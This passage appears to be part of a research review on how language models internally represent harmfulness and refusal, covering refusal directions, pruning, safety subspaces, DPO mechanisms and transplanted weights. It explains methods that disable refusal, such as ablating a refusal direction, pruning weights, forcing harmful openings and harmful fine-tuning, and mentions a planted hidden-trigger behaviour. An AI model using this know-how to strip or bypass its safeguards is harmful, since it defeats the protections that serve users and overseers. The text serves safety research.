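Earlier work had found a similar direction for refusal, and many researchers took it to represent harmfulness as well. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) challenged this by looking at two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token before the model's answer, after the markers that close the user's turn.

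Zhao and colleagues then looked at harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests produced activations close to those of other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, their activations were closer to those of other accepted requests. Activations at the first position therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the second whether the model will refuse it. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean that they are the same and 0 that they are at right angles.

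Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's activations can make it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show which direction was added. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

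A reader commenting on *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' own LessWrong post, pointed out that "No" is a word of refusal, so the refusal direction might just make negative words more likely. The researchers agreed that the direction may work at this shallow level. The objection doesn't affect the harmfulness result, but it makes the refusal direction a poor guide to any decision to decline.

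Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. The classifier in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, the 2026 fine-tuning study, gave a similar result. These findings can be consistent with the pruning results, where removing refusal weights badly damaged detection, because the two kinds of test measure different things. A researcher can read a signal from the activations even if the model fails to use it when it answers yes or no.

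In the post, harmfulness directions differed somewhat between kinds of harm, while refusal directions were more consistent. The harmful-response weights are more like the refusal directions in this respect, since they carry over from one kind of harm to another. This fits the idea that the weights support answers a model would normally refuse, more than anything about harm itself, though a comparison between directions and weights can only be suggestive.

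### Follow-up work in 2026

Several later studies found the same separation in other models. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report nearly perpendicular directions for judging a request safe and deciding to answer it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the activation change accompanying a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer and grew much larger in the later layers.

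In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions for recognising harm and refusing it are nearly perpendicular in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B but closely aligned at mid-depth. Orgad and colleagues, who pruned the same model, located its refusal gate at mid-depth too. If recognition and refusal are still entangled there, this could explain why removing refusal weights also damaged harm detection.

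Chua and colleagues also tracked the signals as the model wrote. Some disguised requests suppressed the harmfulness signal in the prompt, but it returned once the model began a harmful answer. The model could then represent its own text as harmful and still continue writing it, which is further evidence that recognizing harm and producing it are separate.

It is less clear how much these directions reveal about a model's own judgement. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated the question about harm with two of the models from the pruning study. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. It at first reversed 23 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. In a stricter test that matched the strength of the change and compared it with a random direction, it reversed none of Llama's answers, so the causal evidence there comes only from Qwen.

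The harmfulness direction also depends on how researchers extract it. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, summarised the same layer's activations in two ways and got directions 73 degrees apart. Both separated harmful from harmless requests well, so there may be no single harmfulness direction.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) makes a sharper criticism, based on tests of 38 ways of reading harmfulness from 15 open models. Where a reading was independent of the model's decision to refuse, an ordinary text classifier trained on the same examples did just as well. At the same rate of false alarms, these readings caught no more reworded harmful requests than the model's own refusals did. A readable signal may therefore reflect little more than the wording of the request,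 which any capable language model has to encode.

This would explain why the signal doesn't depend on alignment training. Llorente-Saguer measured how often a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one. This averaged 98 percent across 12 small models, and was about equally high in base models, aligned models, and aligned models with refusal removed. Alignment turned the direction by 17 to 39 degrees in three model families and by 73 degrees in Google's Gemma 3, but a newly fitted direction separated harmful from harmless requests just as well.

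Alignment training may strengthen the connection between this signal and behaviour. An exploratory LessWrong post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, took directions from checkpoints throughout Olmo's training and added them to the finished model. Directions from late pretraining had modest effects on the model's behaviour, and those from any checkpoint after alignment training began had much larger effects.

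Orgad and colleagues' pruning study compared the four abilities only in aligned models, so there is no comparable evidence for them. Writing a harmful answer and explaining the harm may already depend on different weights in a base model. Running the same test on Llama's base version, with forced starts to make it attempt each task, would show whether alignment training separated these abilities.

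## Other measurements of what alignment changes in the weights

Pruning for harmful-response weights is one of several ways to look for alignment's effects inside a model. Other researchers have searched for the weights behind refusal, compared the directions in which training moves a model, and copied weights from aligned models into unaligned ones. Some of them report small, separable safety components and others report that safety can't be separated from general learning at all, but much of this apparent conflict comes from measuring different things.

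### The search for refusal weights

Wei and colleagues used the same subtraction step as B-TAP in their 2024 search for refusal weights in Llama 2 chat models. When they skipped this step and removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, the 7B model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six reading and reasoning tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Many of the weights that matter most for refusing evidently also matter for writing anything at all. Subtracting those left the 3 percent of weights that the study reports.

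Wei and colleagues repeated the search using ranks as the unit instead, their term for the simpler matrices that add up to a weight matrix. Each rank responds to one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output. A large matrix in the 7B model has up to 4,096 ranks. Removing fewer than 100 from each matrix, or about 2.5 percent, also disabled refusal while mostly preserving accuracy.

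They offered this sparsity as a possible reason why safeguards are brittle. If a model's refusals depend on a few weights that its other abilities don't depend on, a small change can destroy refusal and leave the rest of the model working. They also suggested using sparsity to measure how brittle a model's safeguards are, alongside tests with hostile prompts.

Refusal weights and harmful-response weights have opposite effects on compliance, and the two sets also differ greatly in size. Three percent of a 7B model is about 200 million weights, while Orgad and colleagues removed at most about 80,000 from the 8B Llama. But the 3 percent figure reflects the method as much as the model. The newer of Orgad and colleagues' two refusal methods needed thousands of times fewer weights than the older method that produced this figure, so the gap doesn't establish that harmful writing depends on far fewer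 weights than refusal does. The older method may need more weights partly because it takes the same share of candidates from every row of a matrix, which spreads them out whether or not refusal itself is spread out.

Sparsity is a poor measure of brittleness because two methods can give very different figures for the same model. Wei and colleagues also tested only two chat models and no base models, so they couldn't tell whether alignment training made refusal sparse. Fine-tuning still undid refusal when they froze many of the refusal weights, so sparsity doesn't fully explain the damage.

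### Directions that serve useful and harmful learning alike

The main evidence against a separable safety component comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues' *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They asked whether some set of directions in a model's weights affects only safety. If such directions existed, a developer could preserve a model's safeguards during fine-tuning by blocking changes along them.

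They begin with the alignment update, which is the difference between the aligned and base versions of each weight matrix:

Δ = W(aligned) − W(base).

Singular value decomposition splits this update into directions and ranks them by how much of the change they account for. The top k directions span the candidate safety subspace. If the columns of a matrix U hold those directions, then

P = U Uᵀ

is a projection. Multiplying another update by P keeps the part that lies along the chosen directions, and subtracting that part leaves the rest. In two dimensions, for example, an update of (3, 4) has a squared length of 25. Projecting it onto the first axis gives (3, 0), which keeps 9/25, or 36 percent, of the squared length. Ponkshe and colleagues call this share the energy kept.

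Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the alignment update contains more than safety. The researchers therefore built a second set of subspaces from base models tuned only on responses labelled safe.

They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-tuned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. They projected each update onto the candidate subspace before adding it to the model, and used random directions as the control. They measured usefulness by accuracy on school mathematics, and harmfulness by GPT-4o-mini's 1-to-5 grades of answers to AdvBench requests.

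The energy kept rose in proportion to the number of directions, in the same way for the harmful and mathematics updates, and whether the directions came from alignment or were random. If the subspace were specific to safety, the harmful update should have lain along it more than the mathematics update did. Energy along the top alignment directions did affect behaviour more than the same energy along random ones, but it made both the mathematics training and the harmful training more effective. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that models are sensitive to these directions in general.

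They also tried the reverse, fine-tuning on mathematics data mixed with 20 percent harmful data and then deleting the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together, and accuracy fell faster than when they deleted random directions, so the deletion had no selective benefit.

A further test compared the updates directly. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates, with k₁ and k₂ directions each, their overlap is

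‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Every pair overlapped more than chance would predict. In the aligned models, the strongest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates, although one might have expected it between the harmful update and the alignment that it was undoing. In the safety-tuned models, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one. The weight results were similar in a model that the researchers had safety-tuned with DPO alone.

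The detailed scores are less consistent than the conclusion implies. The table shows three Qwen2.5 models after training on the mixed data. Each cell gives mathematics accuracy, then harmfulness.

| Model | Before training | Update kept along a random half of directions | Update kept along the leading half of alignment directions | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.47, 1.55 | 0.52, 1.68 | 0.55, 1.80 | 0.60, 2.16 |
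| 3B | 0.61, 1.47 | 0.64, 1.57 | 0.65, 1.69 | 0.73, 1.99 |
| 7B | 0.74, 1.30 | 0.75, 1.48 | 0.75, 1.60 | 0.81, 1.96 |

Compared with random directions, the leading alignment directions add 0.12 to harmfulness in all three models. Their advantage in mathematics accuracy shrinks from three points to one, and then to zero in the 7B model, where they help harmful learning but not mathematics. This difference might be noise, because the whole update adds only seven points of accuracy to that model and each score has a standard error of about one point. But 7B is also the smallest Qwen2.5 model in which Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful generation from trivia, so the projection test is worth running on the 14B and 32B models.

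### Does entanglement rule out compression?

A small set of weights does not necessarily correspond to a small set of directions. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. Suppose that harmful writing depends only on the 4,096 entries along its diagonal. That set is sparse, at 0.02 percent of the matrix, but each weight in it affects a different output. Together the weights span all 4,096 directions, so a projection could remove them only by removing everything in the matrix. Conversely, a change along a single direction can alter all 16.8 million entries.

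Harmful-response weights are individual entries scattered across many layers. A method that looks for a few shared directions could easily miss them, so the failure to find a safety subspace doesn't rule out these weights.

Ponkshe and colleagues examine updates, meaning how far and in which direction training moved the weights, whereas the compression study examines which weights a behaviour relies on after training. A weight that alignment never moved contributes nothing to the alignment update, but harmful answers can still depend on it.

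Their harmful fine-tuning also teaches a model something new, whereas pruning removes an existing ability. New harmful training might work through the same sensitive directions as any other training, even if existing harmful answers depend on separable weights. Orgad and colleagues' relearning experiment is compatible with this, since training on 30 examples restored much of the lost ability after the harmful-response weights had been set to zero.

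These findings are compatible, but each conflicts with the broadest interpretation of the other. Ponkshe and colleagues write that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning, which is too broad a claim if deleting 0.001 percent of a model's weights can damage its ability to write harmful text and mostly spare its ability to answer trivia questions. Their evidence also counts against a strong version of compression, in which alignment gathers harmful generation into its own region of the weights. The pruning results don't support that version either, because most of the candidate weights in Llama also mattered for ordinary text.

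Wei and colleagues' result is harder to explain, because removing ranks is a linear operation and it did have a selective effect. This is probably because they chose their ranks by comparing how the model processes refusals and ordinary answers, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues took their directions from weight updates. Other linear subspaces may therefore be more selective than the ones Ponkshe and colleagues tried, at least for refusal.

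Researchers could connect the two lines of work by measuring whether alignment training moved Llama's harmful-response weights more than other weights of similar size in the same matrices. If it did, the alignment update would show signs of compression that projections can't detect. If it didn't, any compression would have to come from changes elsewhere in the model.

### Toxic vectors that DPO leaves in place

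*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows how changes elsewhere might do this. It traces how DPO reduces toxicity in GPT-2 medium, an older and much smaller model (OpenAI, 2019, 355 million weights).

Their analysis uses the fact that a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) writes its output as a weighted sum:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ.

Each v is a vector stored in the model's weights, and its m is a number that depends on the text and sets how strongly v contributes. Researchers often call each pair a neuron.

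Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then found the 128 stored vectors closest in direction to the classifier. Many of these vectors make insults and obscenities more likely. Subtracting one of them from the activations in the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO training on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered the score further, to 0.208. It barely changed the toxic vectors, and every parameter in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But the model activated the vectors less strongly, because small shifts spread across the layers had moved its internal state away from the region that triggers them. Lee and colleagues describe the toxic ability as bypassed, and they could easily restore it.

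*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) found that explanation incomplete. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, also worked on this reanalysis, which applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. The researchers then set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO values. If DPO worked only by quieting those neurons, this would reproduce its full effect. It reproduced 24 percent of the effect in GPT-2, 17 percent in Mistral, 3 percent in Llama and 2 percent in Gemma.

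The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons pushed the model's state away from toxicity, and the others pushed it towards toxicity. The first group had the larger total effect, so the model became less toxic. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether their vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. Copying the activations of all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. This isn't very surprising, since the researchers left out the neurons that increased toxicity.

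### How small changes could reorganise a model

Given these results, it is natural to doubt that DPO could reorganise anything. If training hardly changes the weights, harmful answers would seem to depend on the same weights as before.

But the importance of a weight depends on more than its value. Consider a weight W in one of the stored vectors. Its gradient is the vector's activation m multiplied by g, the rate at which the loss changes with the MLP's output at that position. The importance score for one token is therefore

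I(W) = W × m × g.

Suppose W is 0.5 and g is −1, and DPO changes neither. If DPO lowers the activation m from 2 to 0.2, the score goes from −1.0 to −0.1. The weight is now a tenth as important for harmful text, even though its value is unchanged. Across billions of weights, small shifts in activation could reorder the whole ranking and make harmful answers depend on a different, more separable set of weights.

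A vector can change by about 14 percent of its length and still have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original, although most of the changes that Lee and colleagues measured were probably much smaller.

Nearly unchanged weights are compatible with compression, but they aren't evidence for it, because neither toxicity study tested whether toxic writing had become easier to remove. The wide spread of DPO's effect in the reanalysis doesn't count against compression, because it describes how training suppresses toxic text, while compression concerns which weights the model uses when it still writes such text.

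The models that Yang and colleagues trained could help settle this. The team applied DPO on toxicity pairs, with no instruction training, to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the same base models that Orgad and colleagues pruned. Comparing pruning curves from before and after DPO would isolate its effect, which comparing Meta's base and aligned models can't do. The test would have to measure toxic continuations rather than answers to harmful requests, because the models never learned to follow instructions. GPT-2 medium is probably too small to show any separability.

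### Small safety circuits and transplanted weights

In 2026, two groups tried again to locate refusal, using newer methods. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaced importance scores with learned masks. It gave each attention head and MLP neuron a switch, and trained the switches to find a small group of components whose removal would disable refusal but leave other abilities intact. Unlike scores computed one weight at a time, this method can account for how components work together.

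In the aligned Llama-3.1-8B, the group contained 3.03 percent of the attention heads and 0.79 percent of the neurons. Removing the group raised the share of unsafe answers from 0.8 to 96.9 percent on requests like those used in the search, and from 7.9 to 81.5 percent on a separate benchmark of harmful tasks. Scores fell by 2.9 points on school mathematics, 5.5 on general knowledge and 1.8 on a test of everyday situations. Results were similar in Qwen3-8B.

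Yu and colleagues also report that a small circuit is sufficient for safety. With everything else switched off, a circuit of 0.32 percent of Llama's heads and 1.38 percent of its neurons gave no unsafe answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a broken model gives no unsafe answers either. In another of their experiments, they found that a perfect safety score came from a model that had collapsed. A circuit that refused every request would also pass, even though it couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In Qwen, the circuit they call sparse included 9 percent of the neurons, which isn't especially small.

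As a positive control for the same method, the researchers trained models to react in a fixed way to a hidden trigger, then searched for the components responsible. In one Llama model, removing 0.42 percent of the neurons eliminated the reaction and barely affected other abilities. Brief fine-tuning can therefore install a behaviour that is easy to separate from the rest of a model, and refusal might be separable for the same reason. But models can already produce harmful writing before alignment, so this result is much weaker evidence about that ability. Yu and colleagues also didn't examine models from before alignment, and their "base model" is the aligned one.

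In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) compared aligned and unaligned models by copying selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matched model without safety training and counting the resulting refusals. A transplant like this shows which weights are enough to make an otherwise compliant model refuse, whereas pruning shows which weights refusal needs.

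The experiment used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, and 30 requests per test that the aligned model refused and the other answered. In the Qwen pair, transplanting all the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of harmful requests, while transplanting the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. In the Llama pair, the MLP weights produced 21, 4 and 17 refusals, and the attention weights produced 5, 0 and 0.

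Zong and colleagues conclude that MLP weights account for most of the refusal that can be transferred. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that refusal and ordinary ability overlap less in MLP layers than in attention layers. However, the MLPs hold about four times as many weights as the attention layers in the Llama pair and about seven times as many in the Qwen pair. Without a comparison between transplants of equal size, it isn't clear that an average MLP weight matters more than an average attention weight. The MLP transplant also made the Qwen-based model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests, while the attention transplant made it refuse none.

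The researchers then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them one block at a time, always choosing the block that produced the most new refusals. In all six searches, the first choice was layers 8 to 11. This agrees broadly with Orgad and colleagues, who could disable refusal by pruning a few neighbouring layers.

In five of the six searches, adding more aligned blocks reduced refusals at some point, and some partial transplants worked better than copying every MLP weight. This illustrates the problem with scoring weights one at a time, as B-TAP does.

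The pairs aren't perfectly matched. The unaligned Qwen model is a reasoning model that had already received further training, not a plain base model. The aligned Llama model appears to descend from Meta's instruction-tuned version, so its weights would also carry that training. Researchers could still use the method to study compression by transplanting layers 8 to 11 into a base model and checking whether harmful writing becomes more separable or only refusal changes.

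### Training that shrinks a circuit

Compression is possible only if training can concentrate a behaviour the model already has. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) shows that training designed for this purpose can do so. The study used eight models with up to four billion weights and four simple language tasks unrelated to safety: working out who receives something in a sentence, making verbs agree with subjects, continuing a repeated pattern, and filling in the documentation of a Python function.

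The method ranks the edges between a model's components by importance, removes the least important, and trains a small add-on to reproduce the original model's outputs through the edges that remain. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task stays within five percentage points and the model's ability to predict other text barely declines. It then repeats the cycle.

The final circuits were smaller than those found by the best existing search of an unchanged model in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, by 8.1 times on average. When Senthil Kumar ran the same search without updating any weights, the circuits were 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from searching it better. Condensing one task made that task easier to locate and left the other three unchanged.

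This shows that a behaviour's circuit can change, but alignment training involves nothing like the repeated cutting of edges. Senthil Kumar found that the training step alone, with no edges cut, had almost no effect on concentration. So the 8.1-fold reduction is no reason to expect ordinary training to compress circuits.

A smaller result in the same study is more relevant. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a task roughly halved the size of that task's circuit, even though the training wasn't designed to shrink it. The fine-tuned models also got noticeably worse at predicting other text, so part of the change may reflect general damage. The training also rewarded the behaviour whose circuit shrank. Alignment rewards refusing and helping, so the closest parallel would be a smaller circuit for refusal. The study doesn't test whether a behaviour's circuit also shrinks when training discourages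 that behaviour, which is the question that matters for compression. Its experiments with DPO and reinforcement learning were inconclusive.

### Reinforcement learning and the spread of attribution

Reinforcement learning may even have the opposite effect on the behaviour it rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025, later published at ICLR 2026) compared four pairs of models with about seven billion weights. In each pair, one model had stopped at supervised fine-tuning and the other had gone on to reinforcement learning or DPO.

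The researchers estimated how much each edge, or connection, contributes when a model solves mathematics problems. They used the same straight-line approximation as B-TAP, but applied it to edges instead of weights. They then measured the edges' average strength and how unevenly importance was distributed among them. One measure of unevenness is kurtosis, which is high when a few edges have far larger scores than the rest.

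In the three pairs with reinforcement learning, edges generally became stronger and importance spread more evenly. In one DeepSeek model, kurtosis fell from 311 to 189 in a typical setting. DPO had weaker and less consistent effects, although kurtosis also fell somewhat.

*Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (August 2026) repeated the three measurements on other models. It reports stronger edges and lower kurtosis in all 12 combinations of training method and subject, but the result for the remaining measure of diversity did not reproduce.

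Zhang and colleagues measured mathematics, which their training rewarded, in models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. They didn't study harmful answers or compare the models with their original base versions, so their results don't show that alignment training generally spreads behaviours across more of a model. If it did, compression would be hard to believe. Training could spread out a rewarded skill while making a discouraged one more separable. Spreading out useful abilities might even make harmful generation easier to separate, if those abilities came to rely less on any particular weight. But reinforcement learning hardly changed separability in Olmo 3, so that model offers no sign of such a benefit.

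### How much a second run would differ

Training involves chance, so repeating the same recipe gives a somewhat different model. This also complicates every comparison of a model before and after training. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simple features, to record which features in two layers of Qwen3-1.7B tend to be active together. They then compared the 10,000 strongest links between features in different versions of the model, scoring the distance from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common.

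Supervised fine-tuning moved the model 0.057 to 0.062 away from its base version. Two runs that differed only in their random starting point were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half that distance. Fine-tuning still clearly had an effect, and the researchers found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B.

The effect of DPO was much harder to distinguish from chance. At the first and third of three training lengths, three of the four DPO models were further from the base than any two of them were from each other, but at the second only one was. Light reinforcement learning had no detectable effect. The DPO runs were short and used function-calling data, not safety data, so these results don't show that DPO had little effect in Olmo 3 or Llama.

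Chen and colleagues also show why comparing with a base model is essential. In Qwen3-1.7B after reinforcement learning, the links were heavily concentrated on a few features, but they were just as concentrated in the base model, where 1 percent of the active features received 42.7 percent of the total link weight. Someone examining only the trained model might have attributed this concentration to the training.

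Orgad and colleagues compared aligned models with base models, but with only one training run of each recipe. Meta released one aligned Llama-3.1-8B, and nobody knows how much separability would vary if Meta trained it again. The same is true of Olmo 3, despite its large jump in separability between SFT and DPO. Chen and colleagues calculate that if all four reruns of a recipe lie further from the base than from one another, the result is significant at the 1 in 5 level at best, without further assumptions. A single run is even weaker evidence, so the case for compression rests on the size of the gaps and on their appearance in several model families.

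Only Orgad and colleagues have compared how separable harmful writing is before and after alignment. The other studies bear on their claim through neighbouring quantities:

| Study | Object | Unit of measurement | Models | Verdict on compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Writing harmful answers | Individual weights | Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3, 1.5B to 32B | Greater separability after alignment in several models, from an uncertain cause |
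| Wei and colleagues | Refusal | Individual weights and ranks | Llama 2 chat, 7B and 13B | Silent, because they study refusal and have no base models |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Changes made by alignment and fine-tuning | Linear subspaces | Llama and Qwen2.5, 1B to 7B | Against a separate safety subspace, but not against scattered separable weights |
| Lee and colleagues | Toxic text before and after DPO | Vectors stored in MLPs | GPT-2 medium | Compatible, since a behaviour can change while its weights stay almost the same |
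| Yang and colleagues | Toxic text before and after DPO | Activations of MLP neurons | GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Compatible, with suppression spread across all neurons |
| Yu and colleagues | Refusal and planted behaviours | Attention heads and neurons | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, both aligned | Indirect support, since fine-tuning can install separable behaviours |
| Zong and colleagues | Refusal carried by transplanted weights | Component types and blocks of layers | One Qwen-based and one Llama-based pair | Silent on harmful writing, but a caution about scoring weights one at a time |
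| Senthil Kumar | Four language tasks unrelated to safety | Edges between components | Eight models up to 4B | Shows that training can shrink a circuit, mainly when designed to |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics after reinforcement learning or DPO | Edges between components | Four pairs of about 7B | Against a general tendency to concentrate, but untested on harmful answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Differences between base and trained models | Links between features | Mainly Qwen3-1.7B, partly Llama-3.1-8B | No direct verdict, but a reason to repeat training runs |

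## Why safeguards fail at the output

Even if alignment training compresses a model's ability to write harmful text into fewer weights, its safeguards can still be brittle. Compression makes the ability easier to remove by pruning, but doesn't weaken it. An unpruned aligned model still has all its harmful-response weights and can use them whenever something gets past its refusal mechanism.

### What the unpruned models can still do

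Orgad and colleagues measured this before removing any harmful-response weights. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on the 100 AdvBench requests that they held back.

| Aligned model | Its base model, forced start | Aligned, forced start | Aligned, forced start and refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
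| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 7B after RL | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The three aligned models can still write harmful answers about as well as their base models. With refusal disabled, aligned Llama scores 0.79, compared with 0.66 for its base model in the forced-start test. The same comparison gives 0.64 and 0.59 for Qwen2.5-14B, and 0.64 and 0.70 for Olmo 3 after DPO.

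The conditions differ, however, so small gaps between these scores mean little. The base models had only a forced start, and 19 to 48 percent of their answers still contained a refusal or warning. Disabling refusal in them too might raise their scores. The aligned models are also better at following instructions, and StrongREJECT rewards specific, relevant answers, so some of Llama's lead over its base model may come from general competence. The scores do show that alignment did not remove most of the ability.

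Orgad and colleagues write that safety training builds "a refusal gate without modifying the underlying capabilities", and elsewhere that it reorganises the model's weights. Both can be true if "capabilities" means what the model can do. Between SFT and DPO, for example, Olmo 3's score with refusal disabled hardly changed, but pruning became far more effective.

Two 2024 accounts of why the gate is so weak have shaped most of the later work. One concerns the signal inside the model that leads to a refusal, and the other concerns the point in an answer where alignment has its effect.

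### A signal along one direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) extracted one direction from the difference between chat models' activations on harmful and harmless requests. Suppressing activity along this direction made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests start giving unsafe answers, while adding activity along it made the models refuse harmless requests. The paper concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

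If **a** is the vector of activations at some point in the model and **r** is a vector of length 1 in the refusal direction, the strength of the signal is the dot product

s = **a** · **r**,

which is a single number. The activation vector itself has thousands of dimensions, and the rest of them carry the subject of the request, the facts needed to answer it and the style of the reply. In the simplest version of the account, the model refuses when s is high enough. Anything that lowers s then stops the refusal and leaves nearly everything else as it was, so the model can go on to write a competent answer.

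It makes sense that training would produce such a signal, because refusals of malware and hate speech requests use much the same words. One trigger can therefore serve for both, whereas the harmful answers have little text in common.

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found multidimensional cones, which are families of directions that can each control refusal. Some directions in a cone may work through the same mechanism, and researchers have to account for nonlinear effects to tell which ones are distinct.

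*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 groups, including refusals of unsafe requests, vague requests, and requests the model lacks the ability to fulfill. Each group has its own direction in the model's activations, and the safety-related directions resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. The proposed explanation is that all refusals share a core of features, while further features shape the style of each kind. In the same study, other refusal components remained after researchers suppressed one direction.

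Evidence from the weights also suggests that "a single direction" is best read as an approximation. Orgad and colleagues tried two ways of disabling refusal, which removed almost entirely different weights. Both worked, though neither eliminated every refusal. The gate is still vulnerable, because a small shared core is nearly as exposed as a single direction. But a safeguard that protected only the original direction could miss other ways of disabling refusal.

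### What the model still registers

Harmful fine-tuning also switches refusal off, even though it isn't designed to target any direction. In their 2026 fine-tuning study, Lee and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained on the original model's activations could still rank harmful requests above harmless ones after the harmful fine-tuning.

After training on a hundred harmful examples, the classifier's old cut-off often failed, with accuracy of 0.60 or lower in 49 of 72 measurements. The scores for all requests had shifted together, so harmful and harmless requests often fell on the same side of the cut-off. Resetting the cut-off using only harmless requests was an unreliable fix, with accuracy ranging from 0.45 to 0.97 across four models.

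This suggests how a model can retain the information it needs to refuse and still not refuse. If its refusal also depends on a signal crossing a threshold, training can prevent refusal just by shifting that signal. However, researchers built the classifier, and the model may use quite different information when it refuses.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's, for the request and for each new token. Copying an early layer had little effect, but refusal returned abruptly at a certain depth. Activations from a harmless request did not restore it, so copying activations does not by itself cause refusal.

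The layers above that depth could therefore still produce a refusal if given the right input, even though fine-tuning had altered them too. In one comparison on Llama, the switch came at layer 15. Orgad and colleagues had narrowed refusal in the same model to five layers, the last of which was also layer 15. The agreement is encouraging, but copying all of a layer's activations transfers everything the original model had computed by then, so the experiment can't isolate a refusal signal.

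Lee and colleagues also show why counting refusals is a poor way to measure harm. Their refusal detector and safety classifier disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests. In 92 percent of those cases, the detector found no refusal but the classifier rated the answer safe. A model that has stopped refusing may still give a warning, change the subject or write something harmless.

### The opening words of an answer

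Qi and colleagues give the other account in a 2024 paper, separate from their fine-tuning study. They argue that alignment acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer.

The probability of a full harmful answer splits into two parts:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the answer | harmful opening).

Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer to 50 percent of requests and finishes 80 percent of the answers it starts, so it completes a harmful answer to 40 percent of requests. If alignment lowers the chance of starting to 1 percent but doesn't change the chance of finishing, the model completes a harmful answer to only 0.8 percent of requests. But if something other than the model supplies the opening, the aligned model still finishes the answer 80 percent of the time, as the base model does.

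Imitation training tends to act mostly on the opening of a refusal, because the base model already predicts the rest well. Suppose the base model gives the opening word a probability of 0.05, and each later word a probability of 0.9 once the refusal is under way. The opening word then contributes about 3.0 to the loss, and each later word only about 0.1. The training examples also never show the middle of a harmful answer, as noted in the discussion of DPO.

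The scores at the start of this section can test whether alignment affects only the opening of a response. If it does, a forced start should bypass alignment completely, and also disabling refusal should add nothing. Olmo 3 after SFT fits this almost perfectly, scoring 0.59 with a forced start alone and 0.60 with both. Mistral also gains nothing from disabling refusal, but it has little alignment to bypass. Lee and colleagues left this version of Mistral out of their study because it refused only 16 to 18 percent of harmful requests to begin with.

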